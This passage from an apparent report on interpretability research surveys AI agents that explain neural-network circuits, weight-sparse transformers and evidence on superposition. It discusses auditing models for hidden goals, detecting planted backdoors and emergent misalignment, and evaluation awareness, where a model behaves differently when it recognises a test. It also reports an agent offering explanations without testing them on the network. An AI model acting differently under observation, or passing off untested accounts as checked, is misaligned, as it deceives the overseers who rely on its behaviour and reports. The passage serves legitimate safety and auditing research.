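| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

An agent that gave every component the tag "mapper" would score 44 percent, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag, so the 79 percent is less impressive than it looks. The description score, which runs from 0 to 1, better measures whether the agent could say what a component does, and the best model reached only 0.59. The scoring was strict, since two models graded each description and the lower grade counted.

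The agents were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unexamined. In one example, an agent claimed that a block detected spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that would show only whether the block mattered for detecting spam.

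When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. Many explanations would therefore have been right without any test, but nobody could have known which ones. They saw the same problem when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

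These networks are far smaller and neater than a language model. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. It has ten components, some of which look important but can be removed without harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the small networks, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a component whose activations indicated the answer for one that helped produce it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that a good score on small networks with known circuits doesn't guarantee good work on a language model.

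### Larger parts of the job

Several other teams automated more of the process in 2026. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that traces a circuit, groups its neurons by what influences them and what they influence, and describes each group in words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates labeling and grouping the features in a graph, the step that took Anthropic's researchers so long. On automated measures, a language model's groups were as interpretable as people's, and the team used the model to annotate graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia. One person spending three hours on each graph would have needed about 20 months.

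Anthropic's estimate of the hours needed is therefore already out of date for this step. But a clear label can misdescribe what the model did, so a person or program must still test it on the original model.

Agents have trouble with this part too. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that required using sparse autoencoders to find features for given concepts. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features that responded to the concept and not to similar text, but fell far behind when the feature also had to steer what the model wrote. They could design comparisons that ruled out misleading candidates, but often misinterpreted the resulting measurements.

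Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built Mechanist, a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises its ideas. To test its reliability, they gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design experiments to reproduce them. Three human experts scored its work between 83 and 92 percent on the use of data, the design and execution of experiments, and the analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. On papers about safety, Mechanist averaged 67 percent. The task was also easier than an audit in one respect, because the system knew from the start what finding to look for.

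In a separate study, Mechanist examined how a model keeps track of what someone else believes, an ability that deception requires. A prompt might say that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to give either the real location or the one James believes. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy about James's belief from 86 to 34 percent but left accuracy about the real location at 71 percent. Switching off a different group of heads lowered accuracy about the real location from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy about James's belief to 100 percent. Switching off random heads made little difference.

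Wang, Fang and colleagues call the result a mechanism theory of belief. The ablations support only the narrower claim that different heads matter for the two questions. A model that just repeated the city in the prompt would be right about James every time and wrong about the real location. One group of heads may therefore favor remembered facts over the prompt, and the other head may favor the prompt over memory, whether or not anyone's belief is involved. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out. Prompts that mention the wrong city without attributing it to anybody would be a better test, and an agent could run it in minutes once someone proposed it.

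### The work that remains

Automation has removed most of the work of searching for a circuit and is removing much of the work of labeling one. It also means that a failed guess wastes little effort, which matters because researchers in this field often start over. Khan and colleagues see the agents as useful now as assistants that can suggest roles for components, write test code and look for mechanisms that the original researchers missed.

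People still have to choose what to study. Before Khadka's policy can start, someone has to pick a behavior, write clean and corrupted prompts, and decide how to score the output. Haklay's and Khan's agents also needed a finished circuit. Mechanist can generate its own hypotheses, but its users set the research goal and the standard for success. These preparations are easy for adding numbers but are most of the problem for deception, and a faster search would not correct a badly chosen behavior.

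Checking also takes up a larger share of the work as the other steps get faster. Suppose an agent explained the 50,000-word transcript in stretches of 30 words, and a person took 15 minutes instead of three hours to check each explanation. The checking would still take more than 400 hours. Models can check one another's work, but the human experts in the *Mechanist* study saw larger differences between the systems than the model judges did. *Mechanist* interprets this as a sign that people notice subtle mistakes in method more readily, and recommends keeping people involved even though the system can run without them.

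Some checks need less human time. A program can check whether an agent intervened on the model, and this check would have flagged 16 of Claude Code's 31 explanations. It can also make the agent record predictions about new prompts before running them, then count how often the predictions hold. Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers. Auditors have particular reason to insist on this, because an untested account of a model's motives may read just as well as one that survived several attempts to refute it.

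## Models and units that are easier to reverse engineer

AI agents make reverse engineering easier by doing more of the work, but it may also be possible to reduce the amount of work. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting well, whether or not people can understand how it does so. Different training might produce models with shorter explanations. Or ordinary models may already have short explanations that researchers missed because they divided the models into the wrong units. Researchers have pursued both ideas since 2025, and some now think that full explanations could become easy to produce.

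### Superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found many more like it in image models and later in language models, and called them polysemantic because they seemed to have several unrelated meanings. The usual explanation is superposition, which lets a network use far more features than it has neurons. The network represents each feature as a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap a little.

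Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. When only A is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When A and B are both present, their readings are both 0.5 instead of 1. Errors arise only when features occur together, and most features are absent from most texts. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit many more directions than it has neurons, and those directions overlap much less than in this example.

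A researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see it rise for A and fall for B and C, even if the three were unrelated. If networks work this way, researchers must separate the features before they can make sense of the neurons, which is why they train sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that circuits built from such features may reflect the second network as well as the model. Their team at OpenAI instead changed the model itself, training small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections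 can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values over the training data. The circuits were made of units much smaller than attention heads, down to single neurons and weights. At the same level of performance, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

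One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP block computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key, so the position at the end of the text attends to the opening mark, whichever kind it is.
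3. The same head copies the second number to the end of the text, where a positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

This explains every part of the circuit but not everything those parts do, because the task uses only 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network.

The circuit for closing brackets also gave the researchers testable predictions. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets. To judge how deeply lists are nested, the model roughly calculates

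depth signal = open brackets / tokens so far

A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 gives 0.2. But a nested list with two in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, less than the flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. They also put an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

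The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, compared with months for factual recall. But they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple, and a program had already done most of the searching. In the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, they could describe the algorithm but couldn't give every node a clear meaning. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one by one, far more than in dense models.

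### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this but doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones, so AI companies are unlikely to replace their best models with them. The team also hasn't scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

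They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention layer and MLP block. Training also required mixed runs, which start in one model and continue in the other, to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

To test the bridges on the quotation task, the researchers changed the sparse model's number for the kind of quotation mark from double to single and translated the edit into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect on another task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon.

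These results suggest that the sparse model's number corresponds to something the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model computes the number in the same way, since a steering vector could have a similar effect without coming from any circuit. Also, both models had only four layers.

### The case for continuing

Researchers often describe the goal of understanding all of a model's computation, down to its smallest parts, as "ambitious." Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have given this goal lower priority, but Gao and colleagues give several reasons to keep pursuing it.

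Their main reason is that sparse and dense models may share patterns of computation. The team proposes building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Researchers could learn which patterns recur in these models and then look for them in the most capable models. The recurring patterns would serve as something like the list of known formulas that helped so much with modular addition. The bracket failure that carried over to dense models is a small piece of evidence for shared patterns.

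Researchers could also save computing power by explaining a frontier model's behavior only on a narrow set of texts, such as conversations that involve deception, refusal or the pursuit of a goal. A sparse model bridged to the frontier model would then need to imitate it only on those texts. If AI agents struggle to explain circuits partly because attention heads and features are poor units of analysis, better units would make the agents more useful.

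The argument works only if complex behavior has a short description in some set of units. Gao and colleagues accept that it may not have one. Even if it does, they expect the circuits for such behavior in capable models to be so large that people would need automation to understand them.

### About 100 neurons for choosing a verb

The other approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, it should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranking ones, and set the others to their average values. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice. With about 200, the circuit did almost as well as the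 full model, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference for the right verb.

Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP block's compressed output instead of the neurons' activations before compression. Circuits built from the compressed output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from those activations. Arora and colleagues suspect that the block's nonlinear function explains the difference. The function acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align useful properties with single neurons, but nothing similar favors the individual numbers in the compressed output.

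They also improved the ranking with RelP, which estimates the effect of patching using a copy of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced by fixed multipliers. This avoids the flat-slope problem in attribution patching. In the earlier example, the slope at an activation of 3 is zero. RelP instead uses the ratio of score to activation, 1/3, and correctly estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the method it replaced.

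With both changes, circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Neuron circuits also don't require a second network, so they have no reconstruction error. The results still held when the researchers ranked neurons without matched pairs of sentences. This matters for deception because it's hard to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model deceives.

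This is still mostly localization. A list of 200 neurons doesn't show what each one computes, and it leaves out the attention heads that must carry information about "secretaries" past "cars" to the verb. Li and Subramani also found that neurons vary far more from example to example than heads do. Arora and colleagues got closer to an explanation when they repeated the Dallas study in Llama. They found small groups of neurons that represented individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

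### Whether superposition was a misdiagnosis

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find some of that evidence while at OpenAI.

Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. With later, ordinary improvements to the design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a neuron covered a broader category, such as cars in general, and in the larger ones it split into several neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a smaller network packs more unrelated things into each neuron.

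Researchers had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody has published another such circuit. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

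Some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains many of these by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role broadens in steps during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the neuron after training would find the combination arbitrary.

In the language model Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions, or poles, can have different meanings. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of these poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

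Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one function. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the researchers' tool missed this connection because it looked only at earlier text. With enough ingenuity, people can find a connection between almost any two things, so the better test is whether a description predicts when a neuron will be active.

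### Predicting when a neuron will be active

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran this test at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. In comparisons with random text, another model could use the description to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The researchers also replaced neurons' strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons.

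The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A description of a Colorado neuron that said only "places in the United States" would do well. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue are the ones that matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic.

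Neurons can also seem to mix fewer unrelated concepts when we look at what they add to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that affects the model's answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

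Shone and Dunlap also studied factual recall, the problem the *Fact Finding* team had failed to solve. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes the lookup easier to interpret than a set of arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't explain how the weights produce the right concepts for one name and not for another.

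Other researchers can now check many of these claims. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, announced a release in November that covers 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

### More neurons in larger models

The 2.9 percent result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

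| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which one expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left that expert untouched. inneratom-ai included it in the count and found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent.

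These counts cover everything that goes into predicting a token, so they are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons can handle verb agreement. They matter more to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal, because that would require accounting for far more of the model, including rare behavior that hardly affects the average loss.

### Readable parts and unexplained behavior

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An auditor would care about such texts because models are more likely to behave unexpectedly on them. testingthewaters also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model's behavior better than reading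 the prompt does.

Even an untrained network can seem to have meaningful parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Descriptions of neurons should therefore do much better on a trained network than on a random one, and a proposed circuit should outperform specific alternatives.

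The more basic objection is that a model could have perfectly readable neurons and still behave in ways nobody can explain, because its behavior also depends on how those neurons interact. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata accepts that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that the essay isn't a full solution. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and that Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

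The evidence against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1, where the tangles disappeared when Cammarata retrained the network. For language models, the evidence consists of preliminary audits and neuron descriptions that work best when the neurons are strongly active. Neurons seem much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. That doesn't show that whole behaviors are easy to explain, and verb agreement is too simple a behavior to test this.

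### What would settle it

Shone and Dunlap have come closest to a test on behavior that matters for safety. They chose neurons without labeled examples, using what activates each neuron and what it writes. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap could also help an auditor find hidden behaviors by comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning. These behaviors included backdoors and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely.

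However, those behaviors were planted, and the auditor had a copy of the model from before they were added. A frontier model's unwanted tendencies may develop gradually, leaving no clean copy for comparison. Auditors can also detect and steer a behavior without being able to explain it.

Evaluation awareness would make a better test, because Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 left open how the steering vector had caused misbehavior. Researchers could try to trace how signs of a test change a capable model's choices, either through its own neurons or through a sparse model bridged to it. Before seeing any results, they would have to predict:

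- which new prompts will make the model behave as it does in tests, including prompts on which it never mentions a test;
- which connections they can cut so that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use, while its other abilities stay intact;
- what it will do on kinds of text they didn't use to find the circuit.

A second team would get the same number of hours with transcripts, probes and natural language autoencoders. Both teams would examine several models, without knowing which of them change their behavior when they recognize a test and which don't. If the first team predicted misbehavior that the second team missed, without wrongly flagging the models that behave consistently, that would be strong evidence that full explanations are worth the effort for this behavior. If its predictions were no better than the second team's, or than guesses from reading the prompts, more readable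 units wouldn't have solved the problem.
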